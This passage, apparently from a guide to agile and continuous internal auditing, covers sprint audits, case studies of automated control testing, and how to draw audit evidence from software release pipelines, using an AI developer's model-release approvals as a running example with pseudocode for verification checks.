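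The chief audit executive must also approve the scope and any change to it. The scope can change often in a sprint audit, but each change needs only a short backlog entry with the old question, the new one, the reason and the approval. Auditors later use these entries to describe in the report how the scope changed.

Documentation is harder to cut safely, because an informed outsider should be able to repeat the auditors' work and reach the same result. KPMG suggests that auditors might record only their findings and leave out tests that don't contribute to the final results. This is risky if taken literally. When auditors conclude that 12 approvals were valid, their evidence is 12 tests that found nothing wrong, and nobody could check that conclusion without a record of the tests.

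A team can cut duplicate documentation. For each test, the example company's auditors could keep one page with the question, the records they covered, the saved database query, the result and the reviewer's name. The query and its output replace screenshots and a long description of the steps. Auditors don't need separate minutes of each daily meeting, and they can write each finding once, in the form it will take in the final report.

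A team working in sprints may also stop before it has enough evidence. Suppose engineers bypass the second-engineer rule for 5% of production changes, and the auditors check 20 random changes in each sprint. They have a 36% chance of finding no bypass in the first sprint, and if they stopped there, they would miss the problem. After three sprints and 60 changes, the chance of having found none falls to about 5%.

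Auditors need less evidence to establish a clear failure than to reach a favourable conclusion. If they find three bypassed approvals in the first sprint, they already know that the rule does not always work, and they can use the remaining time to find out why. The team should decide before the first sprint how much testing a favourable conclusion requires. KPMG calls such a test of completeness a "definition of done".

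### What happened at one Swiss company

*Agile Internal Auditing* (Wilhelm, 2021) gives the most detailed independent account of Scrum in an audit function. It describes an anonymous Swiss financial company whose audit team of six, including its head, adopted Scrum for all its work in 2015. The team had first taken a two-day workshop with a coach who knew only software development. Every member earned a scrum master's certificate.

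Some auditors resisted at first because they were used to knowing in January which audits they would do that year. According to Wilhelm, the method soon became routine. Auditors who had worked alone began to share knowledge, and every two weeks the team discussed whether its current audits were still worth doing.

Then the head of audit left. The successor preferred lean management, which aims to remove waste from a process, and introduced standard templates and checklists. The team dropped the scrum master and the daily meetings, and by 2018 it had returned to a regular approach with a Kanban board. Wilhelm found that collaboration suffered and some auditors retreated to doing only what the rules required, although the team stayed interested in innovation.

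Wilhelm found that Scrum made the work more transparent but often not much faster, because the audited departments still responded slowly and access to data still took a long time. This is plausible because a sprint changes the auditors' timetable but gives nobody else a reason to answer sooner. However, the evidence is thin. Wilhelm interviewed two people, a scrum master and a team member, for 90 and 76 minutes, and the study has no figures for how long audits took before and after the switch to Scrum.

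Wilhelm is also an audit practitioner and acknowledges having personal convictions about the case. The study concludes that the two audit heads' preferences mattered most in both adopting and dropping Scrum. The company's return to older methods is therefore weak evidence that Scrum had failed.

### Accounts from banks and insurers

DBS, a bank in Singapore, tried Scrum in a few audits in 2016 and later extended it to all its audit teams. Foo and Bhattacharya's *Agile auditing at DBS* (2017), a business-school case based on field research, presents the pilots as a way to adopt the method with little disruption. According to Wilhelm's summary of the case, a sprint team had only one auditor, alongside project managers, user representatives and process specialists from the business. Such a team knows its subject well, but its make-up could compromise the auditor's objectivity.

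In an interview for KPMG's guide, DBS says that agile auditing has increased the number and severity of the risks its auditors find, and that the auditors alone still decide the scope. DBS gives no figures for the increase, which could reflect better audits but could also come from riskier products, better data or a lower threshold for calling something a finding. DBS also mentions the agile approach when it recruits auditors, which suggests that it still uses the method.

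An unnamed global bank in the same guide runs its audits in sprints and holds a "market place" every two weeks, where all its audit teams review the coming sprints, discuss how their audits depend on each other and solve scheduling problems. The bank advises others to start with the most important elements of the method rather than introduce everything at once.

An unnamed insurer told KPMG that its audits used to take two to three months, whereas each sprint now takes two weeks, including the discussion of findings. A sprint is only part of an audit, so if the insurer needs four sprints plus time for planning and a final report, the total may have changed very little. Managers would still hear about the first problems much sooner.

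Internal Audit 360's online article *Internal Auditing the Agile Way* also calls the results in the profession promising, but warns of a few difficulties. The accounts from DBS, the global bank and the insurer all come from organisations that chose the method, and those it disappointed have less reason to publish.

### Surveys and missing studies

Deloitte's *Agile Internal Audit four years on* (2021) reports a survey of 181 organisations. Deloitte sells agile audit training and coaching. The headline figure of 45% of respondents involved with agile auditing in some way includes 19% who were only considering it. Another 10% were running pilots, 10% were rolling it out to their audit teams, and 6% had established it across the whole function.

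That leaves about 47 organisations with any experience of the method. Deloitte asked them about nine kinds of benefit, such as faster insight and better relations with audited teams. The share reporting each benefit ranged from 30% to 72%. These figures reflect the opinions of people who had invested in the change, and the survey didn't compare their audits with similar ones run the old way.

Deloitte also says that one of the 181 organisations had abandoned agile auditing after adopting it, but only about 47 had ever adopted it. Many of those were still piloting it or rolling it out, and teams that had given it up may have been less willing to answer a survey about it.

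The accounting firm BDO cites a study by Botzenhardt and Schommer in which internal auditors considered agile methods better than traditional ones. That study too measures perceptions. No controlled or longitudinal study of agile auditing appears to have come out between 2022 and 2026. One of the few recent academic studies, *Adopting agile tools to improve internal audit effectiveness* (2025), covers a single Iraqi textile and leather company and focuses on value-stream mapping, a lean technique for finding waste in a process, rather than Scrum.

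The German-language survey is a useful baseline for judging claims of faster audits. An average audit took 43 working days, with ten spent on preparation, 24 on fieldwork and nine on reporting. Even if sprints removed all reporting work, they would save only about a fifth of the auditors' time. In calendar time, 40% of departments already sent their reports within two months of starting the audit, and 73% did so within a month of finishing fieldwork. Slow departments therefore have much more to gain from sprints than typical ones.

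A company could produce better evidence than this by randomly assigning a dozen of its own similar audits to sprints or to the usual sequence. For each audit, it would record the days auditors worked, the days spent waiting for data, and the time until managers received the first written finding. An independent reviewer would also need to judge the quality of each audit's evidence without knowing which method the auditors had used. Twelve audits would be too few to detect a small improvement, but enough to show whether sprints had halved audit times as promised.

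### Where sprints go wrong

The Swiss team struggled to find the right size for its tasks. Very small tasks took a long time to plan, some auditors felt pressured by them, and the plans often failed because people outside the team didn't deliver on time. At the example company, "match all 13 releases to their approvals" is a reasonable task. Splitting it into requesting the log, downloading it, cleaning it and checking each release would create 16 cards without giving the team any more information. A task is probably about the right size if completing it answers a separate question and takes one auditor one to five days.

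Teams can also hold all the sprint meetings without getting evidence any faster. Suppose that in each two-week sprint an auditor spends three hours on planning, two and a half on daily meetings, and two and a half on the review and retrospective, which adds up to one working day in ten. If the release logs don't arrive until the eighth day, the auditor can only report the delay at the daily meetings before then, and has only two days left for testing.

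A scrum master from the audit team can do little about this, because most obstacles lie in other departments. In the German-language survey, 61% of audit heads named unsuitable company data as an obstacle to using audit technology, and 42% named access to data. The auditors should therefore arrange read-only access and book the interviews before the first sprint begins. A later question that needs data the team doesn't yet have should stay in the backlog while the team works on something else.

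Sprint reviews give managers several chances to persuade auditors to soften a finding. Wright's book lists fewer disagreements as a benefit of agile auditing. Disagreements may become rarer because the facts are clearer, or because auditors give way to managers they have to meet again in two weeks. KPMG says that agile audit teams shift towards judging their performance by customer satisfaction, the number of contacts with the audited team and the speed of audits. All three measures can improve when auditors drop an unwelcome finding.

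To guard against this, the auditors can record the wording and rating of each finding before the review, and note what new evidence justified any later change. At the example company, the release manager might argue that the late approval was only a paperwork error. If the logs show that nobody had approved the evaluation when the update went out, the finding stands. Under the IIA's standards, auditors who can't agree with managers don't have to change their results unless there is a valid reason, and both sides can state their positions in the final report.

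Reporting too quickly can also cause problems. The Swiss auditors found that related findings could emerge at different stages of an audit, and that frequent reports risked confusion and needless arguments. When auditors report a sprint finding, they should therefore state which facts they have established and which causes they are still investigating. After the first sprint at the example company, the auditors had established that the approval was late, but the emergency route was still only a likely explanation.

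A team can also adopt sprints without changing its annual plan. The Swiss team kept its yearly plan while it used Scrum, partly so that it could experiment without involving the audit committee. The company moved to planning every six months only after the new head had begun to dismantle Scrum, and its audits then stayed closer to the risk assessment behind them. An audit team could halve the length of every audit and still spend the autumn on risks ranked the previous winter. After each audit, the chief audit executive should check whether the next one in the plan is still the most important before the team fills a backlog for it.

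## Building automated tests of controls

Sprints shorten an audit but not the gap before the next one. An automated test can shorten that gap because it takes very little effort to rerun once it is built. Most of the effort comes before the first run, when auditors choose the control, get the data and write down exactly what counts as a failure.

### The five steps of a continuous audit

In its 2025 guide, the IIA divides the work into five steps: setting a strategy, choosing technology, getting data, building indicators and reporting results. Auditors can change the order.

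The chief audit executive decides which controls to automate first. The IIA recommends starting with the most critical business systems and spreading the project over two or more years. An AI developer that started with the easiest data to get, which might be expense claims, would give its board daily assurance about travel costs but not about model releases. Senior management has to back the project early because the auditors will need permanent access to production data.

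The IIA suggests looking first at the technology the company already uses. A software company has databases, a job scheduler and an alerting system, which together can run most tests, so a specialised audit platform may add little. The usual mistake is to budget for building a test but not for maintaining it. Compact's *Continuous control monitoring* (2022) gives the example of robotic process automation, software that imitates a person's clicks and typing. A specialist developer has to adjust the software whenever the process changes. At a company that makes 33 production changes a day, a test that queries a database will probably break less often than one that clicks through screens.

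Auditors can read data directly from the source system or accept an extract from management. An extract is easier to arrange, but someone may have filtered it. The IIA advises auditors to find out who can change or delete the data, when it was last updated and whether it is complete. The most dangerous mistake is to treat an empty result as evidence that the control worked. If the nightly feed of approvals stops, a test that searches it for late approvals will find none, even if some were late.

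The fourth step is to build indicators, the measurements that the tests will produce. The IIA recommends a small number of tests tied to the main objectives of the controls, rather than automating every step of the existing audit programme. For the example company's rule on approving model updates, four or five comparisons between records cover most of the objective.

Finally, the auditors decide who is told about a failure and how quickly. Results can go into a shared folder, an email, a dashboard or a system that tracks repairs. Auditors commonly waste the first four steps by sending results to a dashboard that nobody has to check, so each finding needs an owner and a repair date. The IIA also warns that early runs may flag many transactions, and that auditors who don't know the system well may misread the results. Sending alarms only to the auditors for a trial month would let them correct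 the worst errors before managers lose patience.

### Inside the audited system or beside it

In 1989 the accounting researchers Michael Groomer and Uday Murthy proposed the embedded audit module, code inside the audited application that examines transactions as they pass through. The main alternative is a separate system that reads from the audited one. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018; first published in 1991) describes an early example that Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, built for the company's internal auditors.

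At the example company, an embedded module might sit inside the deployment service and examine each release request before the service carries it out. It could use data that the service never stores. But *The CPAS / CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) warns that such modules intrude on the system and can slow it down, and advises companies to install them when the system is due for a major change. The engineers who maintain the service would also have to keep the module working through every later change, and they could switch it off.

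The AT&T team chose the less intrusive design. Its auditors had identified the company's large computer systems as a potentially very large risk, and some of these systems ran as several copies in data centres around the country. The mainframes already produced regular management reports, and AT&T sent copies of these over a data network to an audit workstation. Software there stored them in their original form, extracted the figures into a database and compared them with set standards. The workstation showed the billing system as a flowchart, and auditors could open each part for more detail.

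The software used two kinds of measurement. A metric was a figure taken straight from a report, such as the number of bills held back because of serious errors. An analytic was an expected relationship between metrics. For example, the amount billed should equal the value of the invoices received, minus those that failed the system's checks, plus or minus any change in the value of invoices held over. If the two sides differed by more than a set margin, an alarm appeared on the auditor's screen.

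This design added little load to the billing system, but the auditors had only the data in the reports, including any errors. It was also expensive to start because the knowledge they needed was scattered across manuals, system charts, managers and other auditors. Vasarhelyi thinks the start-up cost was probably higher than for a traditional audit, but that the examination was deeper. He also acknowledges that the team did very little to validate the rules it built in. The database queries looked nothing like the equations in the specification, so they were hard to check. Auditors who build a test today should therefore keep a plain description of each rule next to the code.

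A separate system can also compare records from several applications. Van Decker, quoted in Treasury & Risk's *Raising Red Flags* (2008), explains that business software typically lacks controls over data that moves between applications, because it can't reach the other applications. An audit of model releases needs this comparison because the evaluations, approvals and production logs may be in three different systems.

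Vasarhelyi describes a compromise in which the audit workstation reads a copy of the log that a database keeps for backup and recovery. This gives the auditors individual transactions without putting a probe in the application. A software company should probably start with a separate system of this kind. If the deployment service discards data that the auditors need, asking the engineers to log it is usually simpler than maintaining an audit module inside the service.

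### Settings, transactions and trends

Auditors can test how a control is set up, what happened to each item that passed through it, or whether its results are drifting.

A test of settings might check that the code repository still requires a second engineer's approval. According to Compact, controls of this kind are the easiest to automate because they are configured in the software. Controls that depend on someone reading a report are harder, and purely manual ones harder still. One setting can govern all 12,000 production changes, so testing it takes little work. The test shows that the control is switched on, but not that every change went through it.

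A test of transactions examines the changes themselves. *Design and implementation of continuous monitoring and auditing in SAP* (Singh and Best, 2019) describes a system that turns business rules into checks on individual transactions, and simulates its use on a large sample of payments to suppliers. How auditors group transactions matters as much as the rule. Vasarhelyi gives the example of a manager who may approve purchases up to $1,000 and repeatedly splits larger ones into parts below the limit. An engineer could likewise split a large code change to avoid extra review. Each part would pass, and only a test that added up one engineer's changes over several days would find the problem.

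Tests of settings and transactions look for exceptions, which are breaches of a fixed rule. Tests of trends look for anomalies, which are statistical departures from normal behaviour and may have innocent causes. *The coming age of continuous monitoring and auditing*, a set of slides by Vasarhelyi (2011), reproduces a screen from the AT&T system that plots the percentage of accounts billed successfully on 13 days in March and April 1989. The percentage was at least 95% on ten days, but 85%, 67% and 23% on the other three.

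A simple statistical test would miss two of those three days. The screen gives a mean of 89% and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 22 percentage points. If the auditors flag any day more than two standard deviations below the mean, the limit is 45%, and only the worst day falls below it, because the bad days lowered the mean and widened the spread. A limit calculated from a period when billing worked normally, or a fixed minimum of 95%, would have caught all three.

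Auditors can also compare a figure with what an earlier stage of the process implies. Vasarhelyi illustrates this with an invented telephone billing system that receives records of calls on tape. Suppose 2.3 tapes make one dataset, a dataset holds 130,000 calls, and a call costs $0.71 on average. A 25% discount applies to 47% of the calls. Each tape should then produce about

130,000 / 2.3 × $0.71 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.47) ≈ $35,400

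in bills. If 100 tapes arrive and the company bills only $2 million instead of $3.5 million, something has probably gone wrong between the two stages, even if $2 million is a normal total for that day of the month. At the example company, the auditors could compare the number of code reviews with the number of production changes in the same way.

### Recording a baseline and checking each change

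For settings, the IIA recommends a baseline method. The auditors first test the control thoroughly and record its approved configuration. A script then regularly compares the current settings with that record. The auditors check whether each change was authorised and appropriate. If so, the new setting becomes part of the baseline. Benefunder's *Automating auditing methods to perform control and risk assessments*, a profile written to attract research funding, traces a method of this kind to work at the engineering company Siemens.

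At the example company, the auditors record the names of the three people who may still use the emergency release route. One night the script finds a fourth person with access, and the auditors look for a matching change request. If there is none, the change was unauthorised. If there is one, the auditors still need to read it, because the fourth person may work on the training team or may have approved their own access.

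A nightly comparison can miss a temporary change. Suppose an engineer turns off the second-engineer rule at 10:00 and restores it at 16:00. At the company's average rate, about eight production changes could go out in those six hours, and the settings would look normal that night. Compact recommends combining the comparison with a check of the change log, which records changes to settings. The log is complete only if logging is on for those settings, so the baseline needs to include the logging switch too.

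The method also depends on a sound first test. If the auditors approve a badly designed configuration, the script will report every night that nothing has changed. A good configuration can also become inadequate. Vasarhelyi points out that a thoroughly tested system can develop weaknesses without changing, because another system that feeds it has changed. The auditors therefore need to repeat the full test from time to time, especially after the company redesigns its pipeline.

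### Why a test need not run in real time

The AT&T auditors called their system continuous, but it analysed the data daily. The IIA says automated tests can work without running in real time. It suggests basing their frequency on the level of risk, the rhythm of the business process, the time needed to set up the tools and how closely managers already watch the control. Its examples range from daily tests for duplicate payments to monthly scans for missing security updates. Tests of changes to automated controls can follow the company's release cycle.

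A test that runs every night finds a failure after 12 hours on average, and one that runs every hour finds it after 30 minutes. But if the auditors read their alarms only at nine each morning, the hourly test gives them almost no advantage. Nightly testing is enough for the example company's model approvals because updates come out only every two weeks.

Failures that do serious harm within minutes still need a control that acts before the harm, because someone has to read even an instant alarm before responding to it.

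### The pilot at Siemens

In *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (2018, first published in 2006), Alles, Brennan and colleagues describe a pilot in the American IT audit department of Siemens. They built an independent monitoring system on top of the software that Siemens used to run its business. The system had read-only access to the application tier, the layer of programs that carries out business processes, so the auditors could examine the controls in that layer but not change them.

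They mainly wanted to know how much of an audit they could formalise, meaning describe precisely enough for software to carry out. They concluded that people grossly underestimate this share, even for procedures that seem to rely on an auditor's judgement. To save money and time, they tried to follow the department's approved audit programme closely, but they had to redesign parts of it to separate the steps software could perform from the rest.

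A typical instruction might be to review whether employees have appropriate access to a system. A program can list everyone who has access and mark those who have changed jobs since they received it. An auditor then decides whether their new jobs require access. The instruction can't be automated as written because it combines both tasks.

In 2011 slides on several Siemens projects, Vasarhelyi, one of the researchers on the pilot, gave a rough estimate that fixed rules could monitor 20–40% of the controls, and that perhaps another 20–40% could be converted into a form that a program could monitor. People would have to handle the remaining 20–60%. Benefunder reports a higher figure from later work, 63%, but this is the share of an auditor's actions on an audit worksheet, so the two aren't directly comparable. A company planning a similar project could reasonably expect to automate about a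 third of its control tests at first, and then check that estimate against its own list of controls. Software companies may be able to automate more because more of their controls exist as code.

The researchers also identified floods of alarms as a critical problem. Such floods can incapacitate an audit department, according to *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst*. Alles and colleagues dealt with them by arranging alarms in a hierarchy and sending each one to people based on their role.

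The earlier AT&T design shows how a hierarchy might work. It had four levels, which the example company could adapt as follows.

| Level in the AT&T design | Alarm at the example company | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the auditing system | The nightly feed of approvals is empty | The auditor who maintains the test |
| Minor operational problem | An approval lacks a link to its change request | The release manager |
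| Problem that needs an auditor | An approval came after the release | The audit team and the release manager |
| Serious crisis | Customers are using an update that nobody evaluated | The chief audit executive and senior management |

A hierarchy can also combine alarms that share a cause. For example, an update with no evaluation would also fail the checks on its approval and its file, and three alarms would be no more useful than one.

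### Daily tests at a Brazilian bank

A system can go unused after a successful pilot, but Unibanco, a Brazilian bank that later became part of Itaú Unibanco, made automated tests part of its daily work. Vasarhelyi's slides describe 25 procedures that monitored more than five million customer accounts every day. The procedures covered events such as advances to customers, balances over the credit limit, returned cheques and cancelled tax payments. The bank began with these events partly because they were easy to test.

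Running every procedure on every account would mean 125 million checks a day. Even if only one check in 100,000 raised an alarm, staff would have to handle 1,250 alarms daily. A release control with 26 updates a year is a far easier place to start.

The merged bank used a different approach for transitory accounts, which hold money until someone assigns it to its final place. It had about 10,000 ledger accounts and was unsure how many were transitory. The auditors therefore planned a broad statistical review of all the accounts, closer monitoring of the risky ones, and daily analysis of individual transactions only in the riskiest. An AI developer that doesn't have a complete list of its internal models could narrow its search in a similar way.

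The bank also hired IBM to expand its hardware and install the tests, so even an experienced audit team needed outside engineers. Vasarhelyi says the bank had to consider effects on other systems and changes in employees' behaviour, among other issues. He doesn't report how many errors the tests found or how much money they saved, so the bank's experience is good evidence that auditors can run such tests at a large scale, but weak evidence of how well the tests work.

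### Matching model versions to their evaluations

An automated test would suit the example company's rule that someone outside the training team must approve each safety evaluation before release. The auditors need the evaluation records, the approvals, a list of the model versions customers have used, and personnel records showing who worked on which team at the time.

They also need a file hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one number in the model almost certainly produces a different hash. The script should calculate the hash from the file on the production server. If it copied the hash from the release form, it would only confirm that two forms agree.

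```
Every night at 02:00:

served      = production logs: version, file hash, time first served
evaluations = evaluation store: ID, version, file hash, time finished
approvals   = approval system: evaluation ID, approver, time approved
teams       = personnel records: person, team, start date, end date

if any source failed to refresh in the past 24 hours:
    alert the auditors that the test did not run
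    stop

for each version and file hash served in the past 12 months:

    E = finished evaluations of this version
    if E is empty:
        flag "no evaluation" and go to the next version

    M = evaluations in E with the same file hash
    if M is empty:
        flag "file hash does not match" and go to the next version

    A = approvals of M by people who were outside
        the training team on the day they approved
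    if A is empty:
        flag "no independent approval" and go to the next version

    V = approvals in A dated after the evaluation finished
        and before the version was first served
    if V is empty:
        flag "late or premature approval" and go to the next version

    record a pass, with the evaluation ID and the approver
```

The script checks a whole year of updates every night because there are only 26, and someone might alter or delete an old record. It stops at the first failure for each version, so one missing evaluation produces one alarm. The table shows what it would report for four invented updates, all first served at 09:00 on a Wednesday and all with independent approvers.

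| Update | Evaluation finished | Approved | File hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Monday, 16:00 | Tuesday, 11:00 | Matches | Pass |
| B | Monday, 16:00 | Wednesday, 14:00 | Matches | Late or premature approval |
| C | Monday, 16:00 | Tuesday, 11:00 | Differs | File hash does not match |
| D | None | Tuesday, 11:00 | Nothing to compare | No evaluation |

Update B has the same fault that the auditors found in their first sprint, but the nightly test would report it the next morning.

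Update C may have an innocent explanation. Engineers often compress a model after testing it to make it cheaper to run, and compression changes the hash. If they do this for every update, the test will flag every update. The company then has to decide whether a compressed model needs its own evaluation. If it does, the evaluators should test the compressed file. If it doesn't, the engineers could keep a signed record linking each compressed file to the original, and the script could follow that link. The approval rule probably didn't address this question before somebody tried to automate it.

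### What a pass proves

A pass proves only that the records are consistent. They include a finished evaluation of the same file that appears in the production logs. They also include an approval, dated after the evaluation and before customers first used the update, from someone listed in the personnel records as outside the training team. If the records are accurate and the script works correctly, the company followed the approval rule for that update.

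Passing this test does not prove that the evaluation covered the right dangers, that the model did well or that the approver read the results. In the sprint audit, approvers signed four updates without opening the full results, and all four would have passed.

The hash covers only the model file. An engineer could make the model more dangerous by changing its standing instructions, the safety filters around it or the tools it can use, and the hash would stay the same. The auditors could also hash these components, but they would then need a rule for which changes require a new evaluation.

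The test also covers only the models in the production logs, so it will miss any model that a team gives customers access to through another route. The auditors should compare the list of models in the logs with an independent source, such as billing records or an inventory of the files on the company's servers. They should also test separately whether the pipeline's own records are reliable.

When the auditors report the results to the board, they should state only what the test can support, such as "All 26 updates had an independent approval on record before release." The test does not establish that the updates were safe to release.

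### Separating rules from judgement

A program can check whether the evaluation was run. Deciding whether it was good enough requires judgement, but parts of that decision can still be written as rules.

| Question | What a rule can check | What an auditor or specialist has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Was the evaluation good enough? | Testers ran every required task | Whether the tasks cover the model's new abilities |
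| Were the results acceptable? | Every score is within the company's limit | Whether the limit is strict enough |
| Did the approver examine the evidence? | The approver opened the full results before signing | Whether the approver understood them |
| Was an emergency release justified? | Someone reviewed it within one working day | Whether there was a real emergency |

Working with Procter & Gamble, Vasarhelyi's group sorted audit steps into four categories: manual steps, fixed rules, comparisons between tables, and statistical tests based on past data. The version test is mostly a comparison between tables. Auditors could sort their own procedures the same way before writing any code, splitting any step that falls into two categories.

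Turning judgement into a rule can change how people behave. If the test requires approvers to open the results, a busy approver may open the file and close it again. Requiring ten minutes of reading would only encourage people to leave the file open while they do something else. These rules help find obvious neglect, such as a file that nobody opened, but passing them is weak evidence of careful review.

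Automation can also remove a useful human check. Vasarhelyi describes a clerk's supervisor who may notice that an invoice looks odd, even though it breaks no rule. When a company automates the process, that "sniff test" disappears. An auditor could partly replace it by reading a few approved releases in full each quarter, including some that passed every automated test.

### What language models add

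The AT&T and Siemens systems worked with structured data, such as amounts, dates and settings. Language models can also process free text, which makes it practical to test records that auditors could previously only sample. The IIA's 2025 guide suggests using language-processing software to find missing contract terms, identify policy breaches in documents and monitor internal messages for signs of collusion. Auditors could try these uses, but the guide gives no error rates to show that the tools are reliable.

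This saves time only when there is a lot of text to read. The example company has only 26 evaluation reports a year, and its auditors could read all of them. The second-engineer rule produces 12,000 code reviews. At five minutes each, reading the reviewers' comments would take 1,000 hours, or 125 working days. If a language model sorted the comments and flagged 5% as showing no sign of a real review, the auditors would have 600 to read, which would take about six days. They would also need to read a random sample of the other 11,400 to estimate how many poor reviews the model had missed.

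The auditors should not treat the model's classification of a review comment as a finding. A reviewer may write only "looks fine" after an hour of careful work, and an engineer may ask another language model to write a long, detailed comment. As such comments become easier to produce, their length and detail become weaker evidence of review. The auditors would still have to interview reviewers or check whether the reviewers found known mistakes.

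Language models can also help auditors write tests. The IIA notes that newer tools often have interfaces that require little technical training. An auditor could describe the version test in ordinary language, have a model write the database query, and run it on invented cases like the four updates in the table. Once the auditor has checked the query, it will apply the same rule every night. This is better than asking a language model to compare the records each night, because its answers may vary and nobody would have a fixed rule to inspect.

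No such fixed query exists for judgements about text, so the auditors should save the exact instructions, the version of the language model, the text it received and its answer for a supervisor to review. When the supplier updates the model, the auditors should repeat the test on comments they have already classified by hand before they rely on the new version. An audit team that skips this step has made an unauthorised change to its own test, which is the kind of change the baseline method is meant to detect in other systems.

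## Taking audit evidence from the software release pipeline

A release pipeline is the automated sequence that reviews, tests, approves and deploys a change. Nearly all of the example company's 12,000 production changes a year pass through one, which records the time and the responsible account at each step. Auditors can therefore query every change instead of asking engineers for documents about a few. But even a complete set of records is weak evidence if people can edit the records or release software outside the pipeline.

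### What each step leaves behind

Suppose an engineer wants to change how the company's service handles failed logins. The engineer edits a copy of the code and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the edit into the main branch, from which the company builds its software. A second engineer reads the changed lines, comments and approves. Automated tests run, and a build server turns the code into an installable file. The pipeline puts that file on a test system, then on a few production servers, then on the rest. If errors rise, it restores the previous version (a rollback).

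| Step | Record | Control an auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed change | Author, time and exact lines changed | Every change has a known author and a stated reason |
| Review | Reviewer, comments and the version they approved | Someone other than the author approved the final version |
| Automated tests | Result of each test | All required tests ran and passed |
| Build | File hash, source version and outside libraries | The installed file came from the reviewed code |
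| Release approval | Person or rule that allowed the release | Changes that need extra approval got it |
| Deployment | Version, account, time and list of servers | Only the pipeline deployed, and it reached every server |
| Rollback | Reason, version restored and time taken | The company can return to a working version |

IT Revolution's *DevOps Automated Governance Reference Architecture* (2019), by practitioners from companies such as Capital One and Microsoft, describes how to build such a table. For each stage, the company lists what goes in, what comes out, who acts and what could go wrong, and matches controls to the risks. When engineers submit code, for example, the risks include untested changes and leaked passwords, and the controls include test coverage and a scan for sensitive information.

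The record also has to contain the information the auditor needs. A sample table in IT Revolution (2022) lists the number of approvers as the evidence for peer review. One approval would satisfy that check even if whoever wrote the change approved it from a second account, so auditors also need the approvers' names.

### Separating duties when developers deploy

Companies traditionally had programmers write the code and other staff install it, so that nobody could put a change into production alone. Many security standards still require this separation of duties. When developers deploy their own code, the second person has to check the change earlier, during review. *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from Google's DORA software research programme, recommends using peer review for this purpose and recording the approvals in the development platform.

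Peer review separates duties only if software enforces it. The code repository has to refuse any change to the main branch that lacks another person's approval. This rule should also apply to administrators, and an approval should be cancelled if the author edits the code afterwards. Otherwise an engineer could get a harmless change approved and add a harmful line before merging it.

Developers could still bypass the repository if they held credentials for the production servers. At the example company, only the pipeline's account should be able to install software there. Developers can start the pipeline, but they can't use its credentials for anything else. The pipeline should also send each record immediately to a store that neither developers nor the engineers who maintain the pipeline can edit.

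Some developers will still need access to production to diagnose faults. O'Reilly's *Compliance as code* describes controls for this situation: managers review the access logs weekly, software checks the servers for unauthorised changes, and engineers make even urgent repairs through the pipeline. It refers readers to IT Revolution's *DevOps Audit Defense Toolkit* (2015), which summarises how organisations with compliance duties limit these risks and is meant to help them explain their methods to auditors. The toolkit is a useful list of controls to test, but it is not independent evidence that the controls work.

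Two engineers who collude can get around all of these controls, just as a programmer and an operator could under the old arrangement. But the pipeline makes collusion easier to investigate, because auditors can list pairs of engineers who approve each other's changes unusually often or within seconds.

### What the evidence says about change boards

The main alternative to peer review is a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists who approve changes before they go live. If a board met for two hours a week to consider all of the example company's production changes, it would have about 31 seconds for each.

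DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* is the best-known evidence against such boards. DORA surveyed people who work with software and sorted them into four performance groups by how often they released, how long a change took to reach production, how often changes failed and how quickly they restored service. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if a board or senior manager had to approve significant changes. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Its data also supported the idea that extra approvals lead to larger, less frequent releases, which fail more often.

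The comparison is partly circular, because two of the four measures are about speed and waiting for a board takes time. The survey also took place at a single point in time, so it can't show whether boards cause poor performance or organisations set up boards because they have frequent failures. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals. It recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and its own contacts, and most of them probably already knew and liked the methods it recommends.

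The measure of failure is especially crude. According to DORA's *Survey Questions*, respondents estimated their own failure rate by choosing a band, and the lowest band ran from 0% to 15%. If two companies each made 12,000 changes a year, one with 120 failures and one with 1,800 would choose the same band. A board could therefore prevent most failures at an already reliable company without affecting DORA's result.

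Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) used financial firms' own records to analyse over a million changes they made in 2019. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) reports that boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they considered, and that firms releasing more frequently had higher success rates. Some boards had not rejected a single change, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). Those boards may have approved everything automatically, or teams may have fixed or withdrawn weak proposals before the meeting. Major changes still caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes, according to Pinsent Masons, though the rate without the boards is unknown.

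The evidence is good enough to stop sending every change to a board. It doesn't show that outside approval is useless for rare, serious decisions, and DORA still recommends involving boards where speed conflicts with business risk. The example company can reasonably use peer review for its 12,000 production changes and keep an outside approver for its 26 model updates.

### Signed records and rules written as code

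An auditor can trust an ordinary log entry only as far as the people who can edit the log. An attestation is a signed statement that a particular step happened to a particular file, such as "all tests executed and passed". It includes the file's hash, and the pipeline signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered the statement. *Implement automated digital attestation signing*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends an attestation for every action that a company may need to prove, including manual approvals.

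AWS suggests following in-toto, an open framework for these statements. An in-toto statement identifies the file by its hash, names the type of claim and gives the claim. A related specification, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), grades the record of how a file was built. Level 1 requires the record to exist, and level 2 requires a hosted build service to create and sign it. At level 3, the service must also keep the signing key away from the build steps that developers write, so a developer can't forge a record from inside a build.

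These records show where a file came from. *Secure Software Factory*, from the CNCF (a foundation that supports cloud software projects), treats a file's origin separately from its quality. A change can have valid signatures even if it was carelessly reviewed.

Attestations are most useful when the pipeline checks them before it deploys. The company writes its release policy as a program, which might look like this:

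```
allow the deployment only if:
    the file's hash matches a signed build record
    the build used code from the protected main branch
    someone other than the author approved that exact code
    every required test has a signed pass

otherwise:
    block the deployment and record the reason
```

AWS's *Digital attestation verification for zero trust deployments* describes how a company can block a release this way when an attestation is missing or invalid. The rule acts before any harm occurs, unlike a nightly test. The auditors can then spend less time on individual changes and more on the rule, because one mistake in it could affect all 12,000. They could submit a valid release, an unsigned one and one approved by its own author, and see which get through. They should also find out what happens when the program that applies the rule is down, because if the pipeline then allows every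 release, an outage turns off the control.

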